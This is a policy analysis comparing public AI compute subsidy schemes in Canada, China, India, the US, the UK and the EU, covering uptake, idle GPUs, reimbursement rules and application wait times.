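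The application process explains some of the wait. A firm first submitted a short statement of interest, which officials checked within five business days. Firms that passed could send a full application with a budget, market analysis, financial projections and a plan for protecting their intellectual property. Officials then checked each firm's credit and finances and could consult outside experts. They also wanted a balance of regions and industries among the winners, which is hard to achieve without seeing most of the proposals.

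The Dutch innovation vouchers took about half an hour of paperwork, but they were worth €7,500 at most. The average Canadian award is about C$1.3 million, so more checking is reasonable. Officials could still have used a shorter form for the smallest awards, because a firm that asks for C$60,000 toward its cloud bill doesn't need the same examination as one that asks for C$3 million.

### How a fund can be oversubscribed and mostly unspent

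At the May announcement, Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said the fund was "oversubscribed", according to BetaKit's *Feds announce $66 million for 44 businesses through AI Compute Access Fund* (2026). By then it had committed 22% of its money. A fund can be oversubscribed while most of its money is uncommitted because oversubscription compares the budget with what firms request, and firms request money long before anyone approves or pays it.

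Suppose 400 firms each request C$1.5 million from a C$300 million fund, for a total of C$600 million. If officials find a third of the proposals good enough, they commit C$200 million and have C$100 million left over, even though requests were twice the budget.

It is hard to tell how far this applies to Canada, because the Government of Canada's announcement in May (2026) refers only to "numerous applications" and gives no total for the sums requested. The government also promised further offers as officials finished their assessments. Sixteen months after applications closed, C$182 million of the original fund remained uncommitted. Either the assessments were still unfinished, or there were fewer strong proposals than the minister's word suggests. ISED could settle the question by publishing the sums requested, rejected on merit and still under review.

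Payments come even later, because ISED reimburses firms only after they have paid their cloud provider, usually four times a year. The first projects could run until March 2028. If the 44 firms in the first round spend their C$66 million evenly over the two years from April 2026, they will spend C$2.75 million a month. By the end of November 2026, the government would have paid claims for April to September, or C$16.5 million. That would be 25% of those awards but 5.5% of the original fund, even with every project on schedule.

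The government promised the extra C$700 million 23 days after the first awards, as part of the national strategy described in *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* (Riehl, 2026). The promise made sense if demand was as strong as Solomon said, but the fund had not yet shown that it could spend the first C$300 million.

The same department also underspent in 2020–21, by C$1.17 billion, or 29% of what Parliament had authorized, because its main fund for business investment paid out slowly, according to The Logic's *Federal innovation department underspent budgeted funds*. But Parliament had added almost C$1 billion to the department's plan during the year, so the shortfall against the original plan was only about C$0.2 billion. An auditor looking at the compute fund should likewise separate money added during the year from money in the original plan.

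### Who can use the fund and what it costs them

Only for-profit firms with fewer than 500 employees can apply, so a university laboratory has to use the country's academic machines instead. A project's computing must cost between C$100,000 and C$5 million. In the first round the government paid two-thirds of the cost if the data center was in Canada and half if it was abroad, so awards could range from C$50,000 to about C$3.3 million. ISED may also offer the money as a loan, or as one that it forgives if the firm reaches certain milestones, so the C$118 million may include money that firms will have to pay back.

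The money covers computing, storage and software licenses tied to the computing. It doesn't cover technical support plans or the fees that cloud companies charge for moving data out. A young company without a cloud engineer has to pay for technical support itself.

Firms also have to pay the whole bill before they get any of it back. Take a firm that spends C$100,000 a month on a Canadian-owned cloud under the new 80% rate. After three months it claims C$240,000. The department aims to review claims within 30 business days (about six weeks), so the firm has paid about C$450,000 by the time the first reimbursement arrives. After reimbursement, the computing costs the firm C$20,000 a month, but it needs more than twenty times that in cash to cover its bills until the first payment. A missing document delays the claim until the firm supplies it.

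The government also normally covers only costs that a firm incurs after signing an agreement, although officials can make exceptions. A firm that applied in July 2025 and signed in March 2026 therefore either delayed its project by more than seven months or paid for computing in the meantime without knowing whether it would get any help.

Applicants had to say how much they would need in each government financial year, which ends on 31 March, and winners must keep to the yearly amounts in their agreements. Mycroft's agreement began 18 days before the end of a financial year, so it had little time to use any money it had hoped to spend in that year. Its C$553,465 award would cover two-thirds of about C$830,000 of computing in Canadian data centers.

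These rules favor firms that least need the subsidy. Applicants must have revenue or have raised a large investment round, and according to the guide, financial statements showing that the firm can sustain itself strengthen an application. Applicants must also have a cloud contract in place or in progress. The fund pays for running finished products for customers, which a healthy company would probably do anyway. Some recipients will use the money to run larger projects or start them earlier, but additionality is likely to be lower than in the Dutch lottery.

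If a winner doesn't accept its offer within 30 business days, officials can withdraw it and give the money to someone else, which guards against unclaimed awards.

### Paying more for Canadian clouds

In November 2026 the government raised its share to 80% for Canadian-owned providers and kept it at up to 50% for others. It wants the fund to create demand for local cloud companies (Stan, 2026, *Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds*). The first round defined a Canadian provider much more loosely, including multinationals with a Canadian subsidiary as long as the computers and data stayed in the country.

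A firm that uses a foreign-owned company's Canadian data center appears to be worse off under the new terms. On a C$1 million bill, it would pay at least C$500,000, up from about C$333,000 in the first round.

The gap between the two rates lets Canadian-owned providers charge much more than foreign-owned ones without losing subsidized customers. Suppose a foreign-owned cloud charges C$100,000 for a job, and the firm and the government each pay C$50,000. If a Canadian-owned cloud charges C$250,000 for the same job, the firm still pays C$50,000, but the government pays C$200,000. A firm that cares only about its own costs will accept any Canadian price up to 2.5 times the foreign one, compared with 1.5 times under the old rates.

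Canadian providers probably won't charge anything like 2.5 times as much, because they compete with each other and also have unsubsidized customers. But even at equal prices the fund buys less computing, since C$1 billion supports C$2 billion of computing at a 50% subsidy rate and only C$1.25 billion at 80%. Canada may think a domestic cloud industry is worth the difference. An auditor should then count that difference as industrial policy, because researchers and firms don't receive it as GPU-hours.

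A higher rate does help firms that are short of cash, although they still have to pay first and claim later. The first new call is for health and life sciences projects, with full applications due on 4 January 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Canadian govt boosts investment in AI Compute Access Fund*. Statements of interest are due by 17 December, according to Faisal (2026) in *Canada Pours Another $700 Million Into AI Compute*. Firms therefore have three weeks to find the call and prepare a statement, and less than six weeks in total, including Christmas. The program will now run until March 2030, so there was no obvious need for such short deadlines. Firms that missed the five-week window in 2025 had to wait 16 months for another, and those outside health and life sciences will have to wait longer.

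### Compute vouchers in Chinese cities

In China, city governments issue most compute vouchers. The Financial Times' *China offers AI computing "vouchers" to its underpowered start-ups* (2024) counted at least 17 cities, including Shanghai, that had promised them. A typical voucher was worth between $140,000 and $280,000. The cities offered them because US export controls had made advanced chips scarce and expensive in China.

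The discount varies from city to city. In late 2024, Shenzhen announced a scheme worth up to ¥500 million (about $70 million) a year. It covers up to half the cost of a computing contract for training AI models, or up to 60% for startups. These terms are close to Canada's. But the annual ceiling doesn't show how much firms have redeemed. The value of vouchers issued, where a city reports it, is a better measure, though some vouchers will expire unused.

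A year later, many of the country's new data centers were short of customers. *China built hundreds of AI data centers to catch the AI boom. Now many stand unused* (Chen, 2025) cited Chinese press reports that up to 80% of the newly built computing capacity was idle, though no official body measured this. It also reported that the monthly rent for a server with eight H100 GPUs had fallen from a peak of about ¥180,000 to ¥75,000.

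Falling rents cut a customer's bill by 58%, more than a half-price voucher would have at the peak, so price was probably not the main reason the data centers stood empty. Many of the investors had little experience running data centers. Some had built in remote regions with cheap electricity, which suits training large models, but demand was moving toward inference (running finished models for users), which works better on machines near the users.

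Vouchers can help when a suitable data center is a little too expensive for local startups, but not when it is in the wrong place or has the wrong chips. Cities often limit vouchers to approved suppliers, which may keep a local data center in business but stops startups from using them to rent cheaper or better machines elsewhere. A country can have both vouchers and idle capacity because it can be short of good chips while having too many poorly planned data centers. In India, which subsidizes rental from approved private suppliers, there is a similar question about whether users want the GPUs on offer.

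### Cloud credits for researchers

University overhead reduces how much cloud computing academics can buy with a grant, an obstacle that firms don't face. US universities add overhead to a grant's direct costs, as a percentage, to pay for buildings and administration, and many charge it on cloud bills but not on large equipment. At a 55% overhead rate, a $100,000 grant buys about $64,500 of cloud computing but could buy $100,000 of hardware. This pushes researchers toward buying their own machines, even when they need GPUs for only a few weeks.

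The US National Science Foundation set up CloudBank in 2019 partly to remove this obstacle. It gave a team from the University of California, San Diego, the University of Washington and the University of California, Berkeley about $5 million to run the service. A researcher applying to certain NSF programs can ask for a cloud budget in the proposal. If the proposal succeeds, NSF sends the cloud money to CloudBank instead of the university, and the university charges no overhead on it. CloudBank opens the researcher's accounts with the main commercial clouds and tracks the spending.

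The scheme adds little paperwork because the researcher is already writing a proposal. Reviewers also judge the computing and the research together. But the process is slow, and an academic who needs GPUs next month can't wait for a grant decision.

In the second half of the 2010s, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) tried something closer to a voucher. Its Commons Credits Pilot let scientists who already had an NIH grant apply for credits to spend with any cloud provider that met the agency's conditions. In 2018 NIH launched STRIDES, which instead negotiates discounts with cloud companies for researchers who pay from their grants. Discounts require no separate fund that could go unspent, but they don't help researchers whose grants have no money for computing.

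In Europe, the main difficulty was buying the service legally. Public universities usually have to run a tender for large purchases, which few research groups can manage for a cloud account. OCRE (Open Clouds for Research Environments), an EU-funded project led by the European research network GÉANT, ran one tender for institutions in about 40 countries, so they could buy from the winning suppliers without running their own. It had about €9.5 million to encourage researchers to try commercial services, including computing and satellite data, and gave out some of it as cloud vouchers.

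OCRE offered €9.5 million, but that figure doesn't measure how much computing researchers got. The shared tender may have mattered more than the vouchers, because universities can keep using it after the subsidy runs out. If a program hands out credits without a shared tender, its winners may not be able to spend them legally in time.

### Vouchers compared with cash grants

A cash grant lets the recipient choose what to buy, while a voucher or credit can pay only for computing. Canada's fund falls in between, since firms choose their own supplier but can claim only computing costs.

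| | Voucher or credit | Cash grant | Reimbursement (Canada) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price risk | Recipient gets fewer hours if prices rise; an award in GPU-hours moves this risk to the state | Recipient bears it, but can wait or switch supplier | Shared until the award runs out |
| Supplier choice | Approved suppliers, sometimes only one | Any supplier, or the recipient's own hardware | Wide, with a higher rate for Canadian-owned clouds |
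| Expiry | Usually a fixed date | End of the grant | Yearly limits and a final date |
| Accounting burden | Light for the recipient; the supplier bills the state | Receipts and reports, plus university overhead | Heavy: quarterly claims and audited or signed accounts |

Price matters most when a credit works with only one supplier. Suppose a company donates $100,000 in credits and charges its list price of $4 per GPU-hour, while other providers charge $2.50. The credits buy 25,000 hours, which would cost $62,500 elsewhere, whereas $100,000 in cash would buy 40,000 hours. The NAIRR pilot relied partly on donated credits, and a program that reports such credits at list price overstates its support.

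When prices are falling, an early expiry date reduces the compute a voucher can buy. If the price per GPU-hour drops by a quarter over a year, a researcher who can wait that long gets a third more hours from the same voucher. A program can let researchers wait and still recover unclaimed money early by setting one deadline for opening an account and a later one for spending the balance.

A cash grant suits a laboratory that already has a good supplier or needs an engineer more than GPUs. But a laboratory that could have paid for its own computing can use the grant to free up money for something else. A voucher does little to prevent this, because a firm that would have spent C$1 million on cloud computing anyway can use the voucher for that bill and keep its own money.

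Small users gain most from having the supplier bill the state. A nonprofit with three employees can't cover several months of cloud costs while it waits for reimbursement, however generous the final rate. Canada could remove this obstacle and keep its cost-sharing rule by paying its 80% share directly to the provider and leaving the firm to pay the other 20%. Officials would then check usage records, which a few cloud companies can supply in a standard format, instead of separate claims from 89 firms.

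## India's subsidized GPUs

An Indian startup rents GPUs from an approved company at a price that already includes the government's discount, while a Canadian firm has to pay its whole cloud bill and wait for a refund. By March 2026, private suppliers had signed up 38,231 GPUs for the IndiaAI Mission, almost four times its target of 10,000, but users were running jobs on fewer than 7,500 of them.

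### How the subsidy works

In August 2024, IndiaAI, the government agency that runs India's AI mission, asked cloud companies to offer GPUs and quote hourly prices. Nineteen companies applied and ten passed the technical checks, according to *Fund of Funds to Support Development of AI Infrastructure* (Rajya Sabha, 2025), a minister's written reply to the upper house of parliament. Bids averaged ₹115.85 per GPU-hour, which the minister put at 42% below the market price. That implies a market price of about ₹200.

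The state then usually pays 40% of the bid price and the user pays the rest. The lowest bid for one H100 was ₹153 an hour, according to PIB's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025), a government press release. Two months later, users were paying ₹92, or 60% of that bid, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission* (2025). The better-known figure of ₹65 is the average across all chips, including much weaker ones. At ₹92 an hour, a team that runs 64 H100s for ten days pays about ₹1.4 million, or roughly $16,000.

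Startups, researchers, universities and government bodies apply through an online portal. Officials check each applicant's eligibility, the hours requested and the subsidy needed, and review larger requests more closely, according to Akshita Singh's *India's AI compute race* (2026).

Companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt, may get better terms. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* cited an unnamed person who said the state pays their whole computing bill. But the same article reported that Sarvam AI, the Bengaluru startup with the largest award, received a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore toward a bill of ₹246.71 crore, or 40%. (A crore is 10 million.) The mission may cover the other 60% from another part of its budget, or it may have introduced the full subsidy after Sarvam's deal.

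### How many GPUs are in use

The most detailed figures on use come from a letter that IndiaAI sent to its suppliers. The Economic Times reported its contents, and veda.ng reproduces them.

| Stage | GPUs | Share of previous stage | GPUs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed by suppliers | 33,099 | n/a | n/a |
| Assigned to users | 12,638 | 38% | 20,461 |
| In use | 7,418 | 59% | 5,220 |

About 22% of the committed GPUs were in use. Four-fifths of the idle GPUs had no user assigned to them, so assigning GPUs was a bigger problem than getting users to run jobs. Assigning every GPU would have raised use to 59% if the same share of assigned GPUs had been in use, while keeping every assigned GPU busy would have raised it to only 38%.

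These figures come from the press. IndiaAI promised utilization reports for "next quarter" but had not published them by July 2026, according to Tarry Singh's *IndiaAI's Absorption Ceiling* (2026). The letter also gives GPU counts for only a single date, so it doesn't show how heavily each GPU was used.

### Two official counts that don't match

The government prefers to report GPU-hours. In July 2026 a minister told the lower house that 237 projects had received 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). That is less than 3% of the roughly 335 million that the mission's 38,231 GPUs could supply by running for all 8,760 hours of a year.

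That can't be the whole program. The 7,418 GPUs in use in March would get through 9.3 million hours in 52 days. Sarvam's award alone was reportedly 4,096 H100s for six months, and

4,096 GPUs × 4,380 hours ≈ 17.9 million GPU-hours

which is almost twice the total for all 237 projects. The bill supports the reported size of the award. Dividing ₹246.71 crore by 17.9 million hours gives ₹138 an hour, close to the lowest bids for an H100. The official total must therefore leave out at least some of the foundation models.

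The subsidies allow a rough estimate of the total GPU-hours awarded. Takshashila's *India AI Mission*, a budget analysis by an Indian think tank, put the computing subsidy at over ₹1,100 crore, with more than 85% of it for generative AI models. At ₹138 per GPU-hour, that would fund 80 million GPU-hours if the state paid the full price, or 200 million if it paid 40%. The 12,638 assigned GPUs would supply 111 million GPU-hours in a year, which falls within that range. The total awarded is probably nine to twenty times the figure ministers give parliament.

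### Money approved and money received

The mission's five-year budget of ₹10,372 crore includes ₹4,563 crore for computing. By February 2026, the agency had received ₹401 crore, almost all of it in the second year.

| Financial year | Original budget | Revised budget | Received by IndiaAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | n/a | ₹173 crore | ₹22 crore |
| 2025–26 | ₹2,000 crore | ₹800 crore | ₹379 crore (by 9 February) |
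| 2026–27 | ₹1,000 crore | n/a | n/a |

Even if the agency received its full revised 2025–26 and 2026–27 budgets, it would have received less than 18% of the approved money after three of the five years. To provide the rest, the government would have to give it about ₹4,300 crore in each of the last two years, more than four times the 2026–27 budget.

The IT ministry attributed the budget cut to low spending in the first half of the financial year, Business Standard (2026) reported from a parliamentary committee's review. The committee criticized the ministry for failing to persuade the finance ministry to provide enough money. It also blamed unrealistic budgets and late releases of funds, according to ThePrint. Late releases may have held up some payments, but the smaller budget probably did not keep the GPUs idle, since the agency had received less than half of even the reduced sum with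 seven weeks of the year left.

Takshashila describes the ₹1,100 crore of computing subsidy as "disbursed", but the whole mission had received less than half that amount. The figure presumably covers approved subsidies, which the state pays as users run their jobs. Low use therefore explains part of the low spending, and the money for unused hours is still in the treasury.

### Why so many GPUs stood idle

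Installation was behind schedule in 2025. In February, the minister told parliament that 14,461 of the first 18,693 GPUs were installed and ready. By mid-June, a second round had raised the total on offer to 34,333, but only about 17,300 were installed. Two of the ten first-round suppliers, Jio Platforms and CtrlS, had not installed any, according to Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission*. Their deadline was 7 August, according to Indian Infrastructure's *More than 17,000 GPUs installed under IndiaAI Mission*.

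IndiaAI sends users only to suppliers that have bought their GPUs and connected them to the portal, as Communications Today explained. If some of the 33,099 committed GPUs were still on order in March 2026, fewer chips were idle than the letter suggests, and more had yet to be installed. But late installation can't explain why suppliers now want to sell spare capacity abroad.

Telecom Live also blamed slow approval. In the competition to build foundation models, IndiaAI had received 506 proposals by the end of April 2025. It had chosen four companies by the end of May, 12 teams by February 2026 and 20 proposals by July. Careful selection is reasonable when one award can cost the state ₹100 crore, but the suppliers' chips were losing value in the meantime.

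The 20,461 GPUs without a user may be idle because officials are slow or because there are too few good applicants. Publishing the hours applicants requested and how long each decision took would help distinguish between these explanations.

The third explanation is that users can't afford their share of the cost. Running eight H100s all year at ₹92 an hour each costs about ₹6.4 million, or roughly $70,000, which is a lot for a university laboratory. Of the 190 projects the government had approved by March 2026, 78 belonged to government bodies and only 27 to academics and researchers, according to IANS. The price might explain the low academic share, but so might the paperwork. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs an R&D company at the Indian Institute of Science, told Akshita Singh that first-come, first-served allocation could favor institutions that are good at writing proposals.

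Lack of money could also explain some of the 5,220 GPUs that officials had assigned but nobody was using, though some recipients may still have been preparing their data and software. IndiaAI can't tell these causes apart from the total alone, so it would have to ask the recipients.

Short leases are a problem for some startups. Abhijeet Kate, co-founder of the cloud consultancy digiCloud Solutions, told Akshita Singh that a seven-day limit on leases makes it risky to adapt a model on the subsidized GPUs. The limit can't apply to everyone, because Sarvam got six months and suppliers quoted prices for six- and twelve-month leases. But Kate said more than 60% of those requesting access need GPUs for inference, and the limit would suit them badly because a service with paying customers can't stop after a week. Short leases also cost more. The lowest bid for AMD's MI325X chip was ₹169 an hour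 on demand and ₹85.50 on a one-year lease.

The evidence on demand is mixed. *Push for more AI funds* (Das and Aryan, 2025) reports that AI companies and infrastructure providers asked the government to double the mission's budget in September 2025, but they stood to receive the money. In October 2026, a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The official's statement carries more weight because officials have little reason to understate the program's success.

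In the first round, 14,376 of the 18,693 GPUs were H100s or the newer H200s, which are good training chips, though Subbarao thinks much of the hardware suits inference better than training frontier models. Reliability and support may matter more than the type of chip. Subbarao pointed to past outages at AIRAWAT, a state AI supercomputer, and another of Akshita Singh's interviewees noted that the global cloud companies bundle their GPUs with developer tools and technical help.

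### Buying five years of GPU time in advance

Under the original terms, a supplier earns money from the mission only when somebody uses its chips. At ₹115 an hour and 22% use, it earns about ₹25 for each hour that a GPU is available. Suppliers complained, and in October 2026 officials told Business Standard about two changes. The government is likely to encourage suppliers to sell computing at commercial rates to anyone in the world. In the latest bidding round, for 10,000 new GPUs, it will also buy five years of GPU time from the winners and allocate it to applicants as they come forward.

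The second change moves the cost of idle chips from the supplier to the state. If the state buys every hour in advance and users still pay 60% of the price, then

State's cost per used hour = (price ÷ utilization) − user's payment

At a price of ₹115, the user pays ₹69.

| Share of hours in use | State's cost per used hour, paying per use | State's cost per used hour, buying in advance |
|---|---|---|
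| 100% | ₹46 | ₹46 |
| 80% | ₹46 | ₹75 |
| 50% | ₹46 | ₹161 |
| 22% | ₹46 | ₹454 |

Buying in advance can still save money if suppliers charge less for a guaranteed sale. The state breaks even when the discount equals the share of hours that go unused, so a 20% discount offsets 20% idle time. The halved price for a one-year lease on the MI325X suggests large discounts are possible. At the rate of use in March 2026, though, the state would need a 78% discount to break even.

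The purchase could also cost more than the mission's entire computing budget. Ten thousand GPUs provide 438 million hours over five years, which would cost about ₹5,040 crore at ₹115 an hour. A fifth of that cost would use up all the money budgeted for 2026–27. Users' payments would cover part of the cost, and cheaper chips would reduce it. At the ₹57 an hour that an official quoted for Intel's Gaudi 2, the total would be about ₹2,500 crore.

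A five-year contract also ties the state to aging chips. If a chip's value halves every two years, an hour of use in the fifth year is worth only a quarter as much as an hour in the first. A price that falls each year would protect the state better than a flat one.

The new terms guarantee suppliers a buyer, so they can borrow more easily and have less reason to delay installation. Officials also have a reason to decide faster, because slow approvals, which used to save the state money, will now waste it. But the mission's absorption rate will rise as soon as the state pays for the hours, whether or not anyone uses them, so auditors will need usage records more than before.

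Selling abroad reduces the number of idle chips at no cost to the state, but it could leave Indian users short later. A supplier that can charge a foreign customer about the ₹200 market price has little reason to keep a GPU free for a mission user at ₹115. The state has also ordered its own 1.1-exaFLOPS AI system for a government data center in Delhi, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*. It will bear all the risk of idle chips on that system.

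### The government's case

The government got a large pool of GPUs at well below market prices without building a data center or, under the original terms, paying for idle chips. Its spending also helped produce several models. Sarvam used the mission's GPUs to train two models that anyone can download, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model; their count is a rough measure of its size). BharatGen, a consortium led by IIT Bombay, released a 17-billion-parameter model for Indian languages. Gnani.AI built a speech-to-speech model, and Avataar AI built a video generator.

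Some of these models beat leading foreign ones on regional benchmarks, particularly for understanding documents, according to Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity*. That matters because many Indians deal with the state in languages that foreign companies have neglected.

It is harder to tell how much of this would have happened without the subsidy. According to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*, the state is set to take a 1–2% stake in Sarvam in return for its support, as part of a $300 million funding round that values the company at $1.5 billion. With that much money, Sarvam could probably have paid for its own GPUs, although it may have needed the models it built with the subsidy to attract the investors. At that valuation the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million, more than the reported subsidy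 of roughly $11 million, so the state may recover its money.

Hari Balaji, a consultant at EY India, told Akshita Singh that India should concentrate its subsidized GPUs on a few strong teams because scale is so important for frontier models. The mission has largely done that. By Takshashila's count, all users outside the generative AI projects combined had received less than 15% of the computing subsidy, or about ₹165 crore. That is under 4% of the five-year computing budget.

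## Applying for time on public machines

India had subsidized GPUs to spare, but in 2025 researchers asked for more than three times as much GPU time on Canada's academic supercomputers as they received. On a crowded machine, the application process determines who gets hours and how long they wait. Some researchers aren't eligible, some miss the deadline, and some receive too little time to do the work they proposed.

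### From eligibility to a first job

Canada allocates most of its academic GPU time through the yearly Resource Allocation Competition. Only faculty members at Canadian institutions can lead an application, and each can lead one research project per round, according to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *RAC application guide*. A postdoctoral researcher therefore needs a professor to lead the application. US programs accept a wider range of applicants. ACCESS, the general supercomputing program, now lets graduate students lead projects, according to *Leveraging National Supercomputing Resources for Research and Education* (Deems, 2026). The NAIRR pilot accepts researchers at any US college or nonprofit, as well as firms that hold a federal research grant.

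EuroHPC's quickest routes are open only to industrial users. A startup that needs a little computing can get an answer within two working days, according to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025). One that needs up to 50,000 GPU-hours can get approval within four working days, according to EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*. A university group with the same needs has to apply for a small code-development award, which takes up to three weeks, or use the route for AI in science, which has a deadline about every two months.

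The proposal ranges from one paragraph to ten pages. ACCESS asks for an abstract for its smallest awards, and for one, three or ten pages as the award gets larger. NAIRR asks for fewer than three pages. In Canada, applicants write up to ten pages and add a current CV for the project leader and every co-leader.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, makes the UK's smallest awards of computing time through the AI Research Resource's Gateway route. Applicants fill in an online form and upload two documents. Applications that link to outside websites are ineligible, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, and team members can't use Gmail addresses.

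Companies have more to do when they apply, because free computing counts as a subsidy under UK law. The award can cover at most 70% of the cost of a small firm's feasibility study and at most 25% of the cost of a large firm's product development. If 10,000 GPU-hours are worth £20,000, the small firm has to show at least £8,600 of other spending on the project, and the large firm £60,000. A firm can usually meet this cost-sharing requirement with salaries it already pays.

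Staff then check whether the machine suits the project, whether the software will run on it and whether the request is reasonable. For its smallest awards, EuroHPC does only this technical check and an eligibility check. In Canada, staff who have a question expect an answer within 48 hours, so a professor who is traveling could lose a year's award.

Larger requests also go to peer review. More than 100 academics volunteer to score the Canadian applications, and an application that scores 2.0 or less out of 5 gets nothing. The methods count for 70% of the score, and the team's ability to manage the project and use the computing well counts for 30%. Reviewers don't judge whether the research is important, since whoever funds the project has usually done that already. Deems likewise advises American applicants to summarize their research briefly and use the space to justify the computing.

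After NAIRR proposals pass review, but before awards are made, a committee with a representative from every resource provider matches them to particular machines or services. The committee can cut the amount or offer a different resource (Atkins, Miller and Cuma, 2026, *Unlocking AI Research Opportunities with the NSF NAIRR Pilot*). Some donations cover only a few projects. According to NSF, for example, Amazon offered credits for at least 20 projects, and Anthropic offered 10 climate researchers access to its Claude model. Applicants can therefore do well in review and still not get the resource they requested.

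Researchers who win time on a public machine still need an account before they can use it. ACCESS publishes typical times for each step, and a typical project that started in 2024 took about nine days from request to first use. The decision took 0.65 days, less than a tenth of the total. Winners receive credits, which they exchange for time on a machine of their choice. They took 1.7 days to request an exchange, and operators took another day to approve it. Then 5.1 days passed before anyone used the machine, although accounts are ready in about three days. Researchers may have spent some of that time preparing their code and data. Quicker accounts and better instructions might help these users more than a faster decision, which would save less than a day.

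### How long applicants wait

The four systems differ most in the time between submitting a proposal and getting an answer.

| Route | Size of award | What the applicant submits | Time to a decision | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCESS, smallest tier (US) | Credits for small projects | An abstract | Median of under a day across all tiers | Deems |
| NAIRR, start-up projects (US) | Small, fixed amount | A short description | Two weeks | Deems |
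| NAIRR, research projects (US) | Varies; the committee may cut the request | Under three pages | Six to eight weeks, or three months at most | Deems; Atkins and colleagues |
| Gateway (UK) | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months | A form and two documents | About a month, including access | UKRI |
| Playground (EuroHPC) | Small, for one to three months | A brief application | Two working days | EuroHPC JU |
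| Fast Lane (EuroHPC) | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours over three months | An online form | Four working days | EuroHPC JU |
| Resource Allocation Competition (Canada) | Requests start at about two H100s for a year | Up to ten pages, plus CVs | Almost five months | Digital Research Alliance of Canada |

The UK also has larger awards. Small and medium-sized organizations can get up to 20,000 GPU-hours through a rapid route, and the 2026 open call offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million, according to Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*. The open call closed on 17 July and let projects start from 24 August, which is fast for awards of that size. The largest award would run 160 GPUs nonstop for a year, while a full Gateway award would run four or five for its three months.

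Official decision times leave out the wait for the next deadline. If researchers have ideas at random times of year, then

Average wait = (time between deadlines ÷ 2) + time from deadline to award

Canada has one application deadline a year. In the latest completed round it was 4 November 2025, and awards began in early April 2026, according to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *RAC Fast Track Application Guide*. If researchers' needs arise evenly through the year, the average wait is about 11 months. For someone who missed the deadline by a day, the next one is 3 November 2026 and awards will begin around April 2027, a wait of about 17 months.

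EuroHPC's main route for large projects has two deadlines in 2026 and its route for AI in science has six, according to IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing center. Decisions on the main route take up to four months, so the average wait is about seven months. On the AI route, EuroHPC promises access within a month of each deadline, according to its *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025), so the average wait is about two months. Adding deadlines would help Canada more than faster reviewing. With two rounds a year and the same reviewing time, its average wait would fall from 11 months to eight, though reviewers would have to meet twice a year.

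Canadian researchers can run jobs while they wait, because anyone with an account can use idle GPUs without a proposal. Their jobs have lower priority than those of projects with awards, and they aren't guaranteed any particular amount of computing time. This suits a student running many short experiments much better than a team that needs 64 GPUs together for two weeks.

The number of projects served also varies, although the programs count different things. EuroHPC had awarded time to 2,334 projects by January 2026, about four years after its first machines opened, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026). That is nearly 600 a year, across all kinds of science. Canada received 702 applications in 2025, but its machines serve more than 20,000 researchers, most of whom never enter the competition. In the UK, an earlier UKRI call offered 8 million GPU-hours in awards of 200,000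 to 1 million hours, enough for between 8 and 40 projects.

### How far requests exceed supply

Canada publishes the clearest figures on demand. The Alliance measures GPU time in "reference GPU units", so that it can add up chips of different speeds. An H100 counts as 12.2 units and the older A100 as 4.0. Converted to H100s running for a full year, the figures from the Digital Research Alliance of Canada for 2025 are:

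| | H100s for a year | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | About 3,600 | 100% |
| Available on the machines | About 1,600 | 44% |
| Awarded | About 1,120 | 31% |

In 2024 the Alliance awarded 21% of the GPU time that researchers requested. New machines then tripled the available capacity, but the share of requested time awarded rose only to 31%, partly because requests nearly doubled. The Alliance also awarded a smaller part of its capacity, 70% compared with 81% in 2024. If it had awarded 81% again, researchers would have received 36% of the time they requested.

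The Alliance's competition turned down more than two-thirds of the GPU time that researchers requested and left 30% of the capacity unawarded. On Trillium, the University of Toronto's machine, requests exceeded capacity by more than a quarter, but the Alliance awarded only 44% of the GPU time. The unawarded hours aren't necessarily idle, because researchers without awards can use them. The Alliance reports that many groups without awards use at least as much computing as the smallest award would provide. An auditor who compares awarded hours with capacity would need to count this use before calling any of the 30% lost.

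Request sizes are also a poor measure of need. The Alliance says that most applicants ask for more GPU time than they need and then leave some of it unused. One reason is that it is hard to predict how many GPU-hours an AI project will take before trying it. Another is that the Alliance cuts almost every request, so it makes sense to ask for extra. Suppose 100 teams each need 10 GPUs and the program has 500. If every team asks for 10, the program can grant half of each request. If every team asks for 20, it can grant a quarter, and each team still gets five GPUs. The published success rate halves even though the teams need no more computing than before.

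The Alliance tries to limit exaggerated requests by having staff check each one and by taking past use into account. Even so, a real shortage seems likely, because the 2025 capacity could have met every need only if researchers had requested more than twice what they needed.

The UK figures are more extreme but less certain. Sovereign AI, a £500 million government fund that invests in British startups, offers them time on Isambard-AI. In three months the fund received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU-hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI's 5,448 GPUs could supply 47.7 million hours in a year of running nonstop. At that rate, the startups' requests would fill the whole machine for about 17 months, leaving no time for universities.

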